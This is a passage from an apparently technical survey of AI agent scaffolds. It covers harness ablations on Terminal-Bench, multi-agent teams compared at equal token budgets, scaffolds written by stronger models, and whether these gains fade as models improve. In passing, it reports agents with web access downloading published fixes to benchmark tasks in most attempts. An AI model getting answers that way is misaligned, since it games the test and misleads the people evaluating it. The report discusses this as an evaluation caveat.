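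Hu and colleagues ran both models with extended reasoning switched off. The small benefit from the planning tool may not carry over to reasoning models, because they already plan at length before they act.

### Memory and instructions on Terminal-Bench

Barbaste and colleagues cite another experiment of this kind, called an ablation, in which researchers add or remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. It comes from Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. (Barbaste and colleagues give the finished agent's score on SWE-bench Verified as 71.9%, but the original paper reports 75.6%. There, 71.9% is Codex's score on a different benchmark.)

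Lin and colleagues used GPT-5.4 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, which an agent carries out through a command line. They began with an agent whose only tool was a shell. An AI system then studied its runs and wrote new components for it over ten rounds of revision. To find out what each component contributed, the researchers added them to the original agent separately:

| Version | What was new | All 89 tasks | 55 medium tasks | 30 hard tasks |
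|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 69.7% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
| Memory | 12 lessons about easily missed requirements | 75.3% | 83.6% | 63.3% |
| Tools | A shell that shows relevant hints from nearby files | 73.0% | 87.3% | 46.7% |
| Middleware | A check that runs when the agent tries to finish | 71.9% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| System prompt | 79 lines of general working rules | 67.4% | 78.2% | 46.7% |
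| All four | – | 77.0% | 88.2% | 53.3% |

Across all the tasks, memory therefore added 5.6 points, tools 3.3 and middleware 2.2, while the longer system prompt lowered the score by 2.3. The middleware, which is code that runs between the model and its tools, made the agent check its work much as the benchmark would.

These differences are small for a test of 89 tasks. Each task is worth about 1.1 points, so the middleware gain and the system prompt loss are two tasks each, and another set of runs could easily reverse either one. The memory gain was about five tasks, but the lessons in memory came from runs on the same 89 tasks, so some of the gain may reflect knowledge of the test. When Lin and colleagues moved the finished agent to SWE-bench Verified without further changes, it scored 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the original, and used 12% fewer tokens.

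The system prompt experiment tested only the effect of adding 79 lines to the basic instructions the original agent already had. Lin and colleagues say that those lines depended on the other new components, and an instruction to follow a procedure is of little use if the agent lacks the tools to carry it out.

As in the NanoHarness experiment, the effects did not add up. The score changes from the four components tested separately sum to 8.8 points, but the components together gained 7.3. On the hard tasks, memory alone scored ten points higher than all four combined. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the memory, middleware and system prompt, which all pushed the agent to check its work before finishing, so it spent too many rounds repeating the checks. On the four easy tasks, even the memory file alone led to needless checking.

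The two experiments' results match most closely for tools, which added between three and five points in each. Their results for memory and compression are also compatible, since twelve short lessons give the agent more information with little extra text, while compression can remove details it still needs.

### One model with and without tools

Both experiments began with an agent that could already run commands. Developers often report a baseline with no tools at all for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, according to Anthropic figures that R&D World (2026) collected in June. The 5.5-point gain is equivalent to about 140 more correct answers.

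"With tools" can include several changes at once. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of the same test for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, lists web search, reading web pages, running code and calling tools from code. The scaffold also compressed the history every 50,000 tokens and let the model use up to three million tokens in total. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without this setup and 64.7% with it. The comparison combines the effects of new information, exact calculation and a much larger inference budget, so the two scores can't show how much each contributed.

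A model with web access might also find the answers to a published test. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions. Another model then reviewed the records of each run, and any answer from such a source counted as wrong.

The gain depends heavily on the test. Humanity's Last Exam consists of academic questions, and a model trained on a vast amount of academic writing can answer many of them without tools. On questions about one company's invoices, the same model would score close to zero without tools. Changing the scaffold's design can also move a score by far more than 5.5 points. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's, as Constantin reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

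## Several agents working on one task

A developer can use orchestration software to divide a task among several agents and combine their results. Like NanoHarness's subagents, these agents are usually separate runs of the same model, each with its own prompt and history. A team nearly always uses more inference than a single agent, so when it scores higher, the division of labour may have helped, or the extra tokens may explain the whole improvement.

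### Four ways to organise a team

In one common arrangement, a lead agent assigns work to helpers. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the version behind Claude's Research feature. The lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and saves it outside its history, because the scaffold cuts that history off at 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five helpers, each with an objective, an output format and limits on what to cover. The helpers search the web at the same time and send back condensed findings. The lead agent either starts more helpers or passes everything to a final agent, which adds the citations.

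Running searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. It also means that most of the pages the helpers read never enter the lead agent's prompt. However, the helpers have only the lead agent's instructions to work from. In early versions, these were sometimes as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One helper then researched the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others did the same work on supply chains in 2025.

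A simpler arrangement is to give the whole task to several agents separately, then take the most common answer or have a judge choose one. If each of five agents has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 68% of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, voting adds nothing, and runs of one model probably share many mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, from a small trial, how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Two working programs are rarely identical, so coding agents need a judge or a set of tests instead.

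In a debate, agents read and criticise each other's answers. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested a version in which two agents answer separately and then criticise each other, and another agent uses the whole exchange to write the final answer. Criticism may expose a wrong answer that a vote would have counted as valid, but a convincing wrong objection can mislead the final agent.

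Developers can also give each agent a different job. A planner splits the task into steps, workers carry them out and a reviewer checks the results. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, built a customer-service team of this kind. Its planner talks to the customer, a second agent looks up and changes records, and a third advises on company policy. An adviser or reviewer starts with a fresh history, so it doesn't inherit the reasoning that led to a mistake. But it has the same weights as the other agents, so it may have the same blind spots.

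### What a handover costs

Each message between agents uses tokens twice, because one agent writes it and another reads it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore counts a message of *m* tokens as about 2*m* tokens of use. If a lead agent writes a separate 1,000-token brief for each of five helpers and gets back five 1,000-token reports, the team uses 20,000 tokens on messages alone. In tests of teams building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team grew.

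Messages also leave things out. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, describe each handover as a trade-off:

gain = detail removed − β × useful information lost

The detail removed is everything in the sender's history that the message leaves out. Removing it helps because a model can miss what matters in a long history. The useful information lost is the part of that detail that the next agent needed. β is larger for more capable models because they handle clutter better and so lose more from a summary. If the sender passes on its entire history, both terms are zero and the team can do exactly what a single agent would have done.

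Yu and colleagues tested this idea by comparing a team with a single agent that followed the same list of subtasks but kept everything in one history, which separates the effect of the handovers from the effect of having a plan. Across 18 comparisons, the team did better when its messages carried nearly everything the next agent needed, especially with weaker models. When the messages left out something important, the team's advantage shrank or it did worse than the single agent. The formula is more useful for explaining such results than for predicting them, because a developer can't read β off a model.

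Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, attribute the worse performance they saw in larger teams to coordination overhead, and not just to the length of the text.

### Large gains and large losses

The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same prompts and tools for single agents and for four kinds of team. That gave 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The table shows the single agents' average scores and how much two of the team designs changed them, in relative terms:

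| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Lead agent with helpers | Separate agents, no contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
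| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The average change across the benchmarks and all four designs was −0.3%. The team designs not shown were a debate among equals and a mixture of debate and leadership. The debating team was the best on web search, gaining 9.2%, but it lost 41.5% on PlanCraft.

The results depended mostly on whether the task could be split up. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news and regulations, another the company's filings, and a third assess the effect on its operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and ran out of steps before it had covered enough. In PlanCraft, a single agent needed about three moves to craft an item: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among different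 agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on messages that were mostly unnecessary.

The separate agents did badly partly because nobody checked their work. Kim and colleagues had the scaffold join their outputs without a vote, so this column does not test voting. They report that errors grew 17.2-fold in these teams and 4.4-fold in teams with a lead agent. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from 53% with a single agent to 63% with separate agents, and barely changed with a lead agent.

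The SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench results are also rough, because each combination ran on only 20 tasks, giving a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The finance and PlanCraft differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because they are large and consistent across designs.

It is less clear whether the teams and single agents had equal resources. Kim and colleagues matched them at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Yet teams with a lead agent succeeded about as often as single agents but had only a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens in total. The matching may not have counted the text each agent had to read. Yang and Shi also point out that Kim and colleagues describe no token limit that the software enforced during each task.

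### The same tokens for one agent and for a team

A fair test compares a team of agents with the best single agent possible on the same budget. Anthropic's best-known result comes from a comparison that did not match budgets. Its research system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the helpers, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal evaluation. But Anthropic's single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic's explanation is that teams "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance.

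Tran and Kiela tested single agents and teams with the same total budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required connecting several facts, and the agents had no tools.

For example, a single agent with a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens can use all of them in one line of reasoning to answer "Which river flows through the birthplace of the architect who designed the library at the university where this chemist taught?" In a team with the same budget, a planner divides the question into four steps (the university, the architect, the birthplace and the river). Each worker gets 250 tokens and passes its result to the next, and a final agent writes the answer. If the chemist taught at two universities and the first worker names only one, the later workers have no reason to consider the other. A single agent that finds nothing about the architect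 of the first university's library can go back and try the second university.

On four-step questions like this one, a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters answered 40.7% correctly as a single agent and 32.0% as a team working in sequence. Giving each worker more tokens to think with did not help much. With a total budget of 10,000 tokens, the team scored 32.7%, well below the single agent's score with 1,000.

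The comparison also slightly favours the team, because Tran and Kiela's count leaves out some of the compute that the team uses. It includes almost nothing for the planner and the final agent, and it excludes the messages that each worker has to read.

The averages over four models and two sets of questions show how the other designs did:

| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
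| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Workers in sequence | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Workers on separate subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Different roles in parallel | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Separate attempts with a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens is weak evidence, because 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning. Gemini models also follow the limits only loosely, and a team that calls the model several times can do more thinking within the same nominal budget. At 1,000 tokens the single agent was ahead of every team, and at 10,000 most of the team designs had nearly caught up.

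One exception was debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, which scored 47.0% on the four-step questions, compared with 41.9% for the single agent. But when Tran and Kiela told the single agent to list possible interpretations of the question before answering, it scored 45.5%, closing most of the gap.

Tran and Kiela explain the overall pattern with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. A message that an agent writes from its history can't contain more information about the answer than the history does, so an ideal reader would never do better with the message than with the history. Real models are not ideal readers, and when they replaced 70% of the words in the input with random ones, the team working in sequence did better than the single agent. When they only added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead.

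### Tests with tools and stronger baselines

Yang and Shi tested their customer-service team on tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with another model playing the customer. Software kept a running count of all the tokens the agents wrote, and the team's limit was four times what a single agent needed in a fairly long conversation. The team still did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 combinations of model and business, and tied in the other. The average loss was about 28 percentage points.

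Most of the loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. For one model on the telecoms tasks, the single agent succeeded 34% of the time and the team 12%. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit, the team matched the single agent's success rate but used 5.5 times as many tokens. They also had one agent plan and review its own work in a single history under the team's limit. This agent succeeded 36% of the time, so planning and reviewing were not the problem.

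The team did have a serious design fault. Its planner could not see the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and when the planner ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only a quarter of the time. A better-designed team would probably have lost by less. The planner also could not divide the work in advance, because the customer revealed information a little at a time.

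A majority vote can also beat elaborate teams of agents. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a majority vote among five answers from the same model with six systems that automatically design a team for each task or benchmark. The vote usually did as well or better, sometimes at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was the maths part of Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited from the teams.

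Jwalapuram and colleagues then created a task suited to a team, which involves extracting share prices from long tables and working out when each of several investors reached a target. With most of the models, a team that experts designed for this task gave better results for its cost than voting did. The team assigned each investor to separate agents and used ordinary Python code to direct them and compare the results, so some of its advantage must have come from the code rather than the extra agents.

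### When a team is worth the tokens

At equal inference budgets, orchestration has so far added little capability on most tasks. It is mainly useful when a single agent can't turn a larger budget into better results. In Tran and Kiela's tests, raising the single agent's budget from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens added less than one point to its average score. A team can also split material that is too long for one context window across several windows instead of compressing it.

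Broad searches are the strongest case for using teams of agents, but none of the strict equal-budget tests covers them. Anthropic's example is finding every board member of the technology companies in the S&P 500. A team found them by dividing up the companies, while a single agent searched slowly and failed. A single agent with the same number of tokens and good notes might also have succeeded, though it would have taken much longer.

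A hundred agents running the 10¹¹-parameter model from the earlier example, each processing ten million tokens, would together use 1/50,000 of the model's training compute.

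## Scaffolds written by AI systems

People designed most of the scaffolds described so far, although an AI system wrote the Terminal-Bench components that Lin and colleagues tested. A scaffold is only code and text, and current models write both well, so a developer can have a model design one. The design work uses inference compute, but it doesn't have to be repeated when people use the scaffold.

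### The search loop

Most of these methods use the same loop. A builder model starts with a simple scaffold and a small set of tasks with known answers, called the validation set. It runs the scaffold on those tasks, reads the records of the failures and looks for a cause. Then it rewrites part of the scaffold, tests the new version and keeps it if the score improves. The loop doesn't change the weights of the builder or of the target, which is the model inside the scaffold.

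In the invoice example, the validation set might be 50 invoices that an accountant has already checked. The builder finds that the agent missed six duplicates because one supplier appears as both "Smith Ltd" and "Smith Limited". It adds a function that standardizes names. The agent now catches five of the six, and the next round starts from this version.

Picking the best of many versions makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose a builder writes 60 equally good scaffolds, each of which would get half of all possible questions right. On a validation set of 20 questions, the top scorer would get about 75% by chance. A reliable result therefore requires testing the winner on held-out tasks, which the builder never sees and which play no part in choosing the winner.

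### What the builder may change

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had GPT-4 write agents for a weaker model, GPT-3.5. Their method is usually called ADAS. They supplied a framework of under 100 lines, and GPT-4 could write only one function, which took in a task and returned an answer. It could choose the prompts, the number of calls and the order of the steps. After 30 rounds, the best agent scored 53.4% on held-out maths problems in several languages, compared with 39.0% for the best human design. On graduate-level science questions, the lead was three points, within the margin of error. Hu, Lu and Clune suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer those questions, and that rearranging its calls could not supply that knowledge.

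*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a basic coding agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and let it edit all of its own code. The agent could not edit the outer program, which stored the working versions and chose which to modify next. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. This version replaces the proof with a test. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. Some changes gave it better tools, such as one for replacing a single passage of a file. Others used more inference, such as making several attempts and having a model choose among them.

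When the original agent did all the rewriting instead, the gains soon levelled off, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making further improvements. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists more recent systems that also let the agent edit the modification procedure.

A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks. A run of *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) takes a few hours and typically tests about 60 scaffolds. The builder, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, writes a Python file that controls the target's prompts, retrieval, memory and orchestration. It can search a folder containing the code, scores and full run records of every earlier attempt, which an inspector might also want to read. On a text classification task, the best scaffold scored 56.7% on the search tasks when the builder had the run records, and 41.3% when it had only the code and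 scores.

### A strong builder and a weaker target

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether a strong model can help a weaker one in this way. The test used 3,900 questions from four theory-of-mind benchmarks, which measure whether a model can work out what people in a story know, believe and want. In a typical question, someone leaves the room before an object is moved, and the model must say where that person will look for it.

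The builders were eight models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok families, with Opus 4.7 tested at four levels of reasoning effort. Each worked inside a commercial coding tool and received 195 of the questions (5%) with their answers. It could write any code that would run on new questions. Qian and colleagues ran each combination of builder, coding tool and target three times, for a total of 72 runs. The target was GPT-5.4-mini in 57 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the other 15.

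GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% across the four benchmarks with a plain prompt. The paper's headline figure of 91% comes from the best run, in which GPT-5.5 wrote the scaffold. The 57 runs averaged 76%, and all of them beat the plain prompt. The full-size GPT-5.4 scored 62% with a plain prompt, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 94% in a scaffold that people had designed for such questions.

| Benchmark | Plain prompt | Scaffolds by GPT-5.5 | Scaffold by people | Answered by code alone, all builders |
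|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% | 100% | 95% | 94% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% | 80% | 87% | 51% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% | 84% | 98% | 44% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% | 86% | 96% | 36% |

The scaffolds mostly helped by giving the target less to do. All 57 forced its answers into a fixed format, 54 sent each question to a procedure specific to its benchmark, and 31 included code that solved some questions outright. Among the runs that recorded how each question was answered, those that relied more on code tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72). In one of Opus 4.7's runs, which scored 88%, code answered nearly every question, so the target, GPT-5.4-mini, contributed almost nothing. Scaffolds that prompted the target to reason step by step did no better than those that didn't.

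GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68% with scaffolds it wrote for itself and 87.5% with scaffolds written by GPT-5.5. The second score is about 39 points above the plain prompt, and the small model could have produced roughly half of that gain without help. The other half is a better estimate of what GPT-5.5 added than the full 39 points.

These benchmarks suit the method unusually well because their questions are short and have a few set answers, and BigToM's questions come from templates. A builder that works out the template can write rules that answer every question. The builders also practised on questions from the same four benchmarks used in the final test, so the study can't show whether their scaffolds would work on other benchmarks.

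The starting score was also low for reasons that may have little to do with social reasoning. BigToM and MMToM-QA questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, but the plain prompt scored only 41% on MMToM-QA. The model was probably misreading some questions or giving answers that the scoring program couldn't use, and a scaffold can easily fix both problems. The scaffolds helped less where the reasoning was hard. On Hi-ToM's most deeply nested questions, about what one person thinks another thinks a third thinks and so on, the eight best scaffolds averaged 70%.

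### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a much harder test for a builder, because each game has its own rules and the player has to discover them by playing. The score, out of 100, is higher when the player finishes levels in few moves compared with a human. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) gave seven models a nearly empty folder and asked each to write a complete scaffold and then play the games through it. In each of 27 runs, the model saw records from five practice games and revised its scaffold twice. All three versions of each scaffold were tested on the practice games and on 20 others, making 2,025 evaluations.

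The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the practice games but by only 2.80 on the other 20, from 24.5 to 27.3. The 95% interval for the 2.80-point gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have had no average benefit on unfamiliar games. Fifteen scaffolds improved and twelve got worse.

This result doesn't contradict the theory-of-mind study, because the 2.80 points measure only the gain from revision. The first versions scored from 0 to 97, and GPT-6 Astra's final versions scored from 92 to 98.

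Part of the trouble was that the builders kept changes that didn't help. They could have left a scaffold unchanged, but they rewrote it all 54 times. If Lehmann and Vahdati had used whichever version did best on the practice games, the average gain would have been 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test.

Much better scaffolds exist for these games. *Schema* (2026) describes one that raised the scores of four model configurations from between 1% and 20% to between 86% and 99%. Lehmann and Vahdati compare their results with those of Tycho, another scaffold developed under human direction. With Opus 5, Tycho scored 100 on the same 20 games, while the scaffolds Opus 5 wrote for itself averaged 40 at the same reasoning setting. But Tycho made roughly 600 model calls per game and the self-written scaffolds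 made about 18, so extra inference may explain some of the gap.

Scaffold search also failed to improve scores on new tasks in Terminal-Bench. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran Lin and colleagues' method on 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best version of the scaffold, and tested that version on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the search. This casts doubt on earlier results from searches that used the same tasks for tuning and scoring, including the 37.6% that Meta-Harness reached on Terminal-Bench with Claude Haiku 4.5, two points above the best human-designed agent.

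Wang and colleagues also compared the search with trying each task five times on a similar budget and letting the model pick its best attempt without access to the tests. The repeated attempts raised the average on the full benchmark from 68.2% to 72.3%, while scaffold search lowered it slightly. The search did much better when the agent could rewrite its scaffold during each ARC-AGI-3 game. Opus 4.8 then scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 for a fixed scaffold with the same limit on moves. In that experiment, each scaffold only had to work on the game being played.

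### Small models running a large model's code

When GPT-5.5 writes a scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini, some of the system's ability comes from the stronger model, but the small model's training compute stays the same. Anyone with the scaffold's files can use them without access to the model that wrote them, and the scaffold can be written for a small open-weight model that runs on their own computer.

The search itself takes little compute. In the most demanding case that Lee and colleagues studied, testing one scaffold produced up to ten million tokens of records. Sixty such tests would produce 600 million tokens, which would take the 10¹¹-parameter model in the earlier example about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/80,000 of its training compute. Rereading the records would add to this, but even a hundredfold increase would keep the total close to 0.1% of training compute. Lehmann and Vahdati spent about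 $50 on model calls to write and revise each scaffold, and most of their $18,000 total on playing the games. Searches are also becoming more efficient. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports a higher development score than Meta-Harness on one agent benchmark after 391 trial runs, compared with 1,400 for Meta-Harness.

How much a small model gains from a scaffold depends on whether the model that builds it can work out the solution in advance. In the theory-of-mind study, the builder often could. The benefit was much smaller on olympiad maths, where Opus 4.6 wrote a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems. It raised the scores of five smaller models by an average of 4.7 points on 200 new problems, and four of the five had played no part in the search for the scaffold. But an ordinary keyword search of the same collection raised scores by 3.4 points, so the builder's design added only 1.3.

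Coding falls in between. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised o3-mini's score on SWE-bench tasks from 23% to 33%, and it doubled the starting agent's score on a different coding benchmark. These are real gains on varied work, but the starting agent was deliberately basic, and the experiment was not designed to test transfer from a strong model to a weak one.

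Lehmann and Vahdati tested that transfer directly on ARC-AGI-3 and found that GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffolds did not improve the play of two weaker models, Terra and Luna, which had scored below 5 with their own scaffolds. This is probably because the model playing the game has to work out rules that the model writing the scaffold did not know when it wrote the code.

The evidence is therefore good for short questions with a regular structure but limited for open-ended work. For those short questions, a cap on the deployed model's training compute does not cap what the system can do, because the scaffold may contain the work of a model trained with far more compute than the cap allows. A cap that also covered the models that write scaffolds could prevent developers from training stronger ones, but it would not affect scaffolds already written.

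## Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

Existing scaffolds may lose their value if newer models can do the same work unaided. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) gives the fullest version of this view. Developers build a scaffold to make up for something the model does badly, train the next model inside it, and then delete the parts the new model no longer needs. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to continue a task across several context windows by compacting its history, and Anthropic's engineers recently deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt.

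If this view is right, a model's score in a minimal scaffold should move closer to its score in the best one as models improve, and outsiders could add little to a strong model after its release. But training inside a scaffold can also make a model depend on it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites work in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while base models varied far less.

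### Smaller leads in bug fixing

The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard has results for the same Claude models in several scaffolds. Hu and colleagues compared three of them with mini-swe-agent, the minimal loop. A stronger model leaves fewer unsolved bugs, so a scaffold's lead could shrink even if the scaffold were just as useful on the bugs that remain. The last column allows for this by dividing each lead by the share of bugs that the model failed to fix in the minimal loop:

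| Scaffold | Model | Minimal loop | Lead (points) | Lead as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.80% | 13.60 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.93% | 5.47 | 16% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.80% | 9.60 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.93% | 4.07 | 12% |
| "Tools" entry | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.80% | 10.40 | 22% |
| "Tools" entry | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.93% | 7.47 | 21% |
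| "Tools" entry | Claude 4 Opus | 67.60% | 5.60 | 17% |

OpenHands and SWE-agent themselves became less useful with the newer model. The gain from the "Tools" entry also fell between the two Sonnet models, but mostly because there were fewer bugs left to fix.

Hu and colleagues also ran their own comparison of the minimal loop and OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. With five Qwen models, OpenCode's lead narrowed from about 6 points for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. With DeepSeek models, the lead was small for the weakest, larger for the middle ones and only 0.6 points, or about two tasks, for the strongest. Hu and colleagues suggest that very weak models can't make use of a complex scaffold and very strong ones don't need it for these tasks.

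More recent models show a similar pattern. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, November 2026) analyses coding results from Ramp, a business software company that ran each model in its developer's own scaffold and in a generic one with only a shell. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% in its own scaffold and 73.0% in the generic one, and Claude Opus 5.5 did 3.4 points better in the generic one. Weaker models lost the most in the generic scaffold: 9.8 points for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, and 9.0 for Grok 4.7. General ability can't fully explain the losses, though, because Muse Wonder lost only 0.8 points despite scoring 41 on a general index of model ability, almost the same as Terra's 42.

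A test that the strong model already passes can't show any gain. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) describes an experiment in which Naresh Jain had agents build the same web service ten times with and without extra scaffolding, which consisted of detailed specifications and a procedure for checking the work. GPT-6 Sol passed all 178 acceptance tests every time, with or without the scaffolding, but used 10.5 times as many tokens with it. A cheaper model went from three fully successful runs out of ten to all ten when given the scaffolding. The scaffolding was wasteful for Sol on this task, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would help Sol with a harder one.

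Scaffolds can also lose their value when a specific limit on the model is removed. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a scaffold that shortens old tool results and responds when the agent gets stuck. With a context window of 20,480 tokens, it raised the number of solved SWE-bench Verified tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a much larger window, it made little difference on two of three benchmarks but still helped on the third, FeatureBench.

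### Changing the scaffold or just running it again

Most of these comparisons ran each model once in each scaffold. Agents' results vary from run to run, so some apparent scaffold effects are due to chance. Liu and Han measured this variation by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent, and repeating some runs unchanged. The agents had no web access, but in early runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents had downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts.

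On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in the minimal loop and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 of the other tasks, its scores ranged from 93.1% to 95.1%.

The same study also casts doubt on the idea that weak models need elaborate scaffolds. Its weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 15 and 13 of the hard tasks in two runs with the minimal loop, and 10 or 11 with the larger scaffolds. This may be because even small models from 2026 have had a lot of training on coding tasks; Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved about 70% of the easier tasks with the minimal loop.

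A few combinations of scaffold and model did make a difference. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. But OpenCode led the minimal loop by 14 points on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A scaffold's result with one model therefore doesn't reliably predict its result with another.

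A small average difference between scaffolds can also hide larger differences on particular kinds of task. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared Anthropic's own scaffold with a neutral one, using Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private tasks, and found an overall difference of 1.25 points. Anthropic's scaffold scored 9 points lower on work in existing software projects but nearly 24 points higher on programming contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, and only 19 were contest problems, so the pattern needs to be tested again.

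Scaffolds with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Across scaffolds, the same model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, while its tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to about 40. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.1 million.

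The fortyfold difference is probably too large. Goose's total averages only about 750 tokens per turn, including failed attempts. That is implausibly few for an agent that has to read its instructions and a growing history, so Goose's count probably leaves out much of the text the model reread. Vats and Golev mention token accounting as a possible cause of the difference. Liu and Han, who priced each run from a full breakdown of its tokens, found that the most expensive scaffold cost between 3% and 300% more than the cheapest, depending on the model. In the 300% case, the extra spending did not detectably increase the number of tasks solved.

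### The GAIA comparison

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the clearest challenge to the absorption view. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. One hypothesis was that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models.

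The study used five models and three scaffolds. The first was ReAct, a simple reason-and-act loop. The second scaffold divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress. The third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. Starace planned three attempts at each of 139 questions for every combination and completed 5,907 of the 6,255 runs. The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold:

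| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
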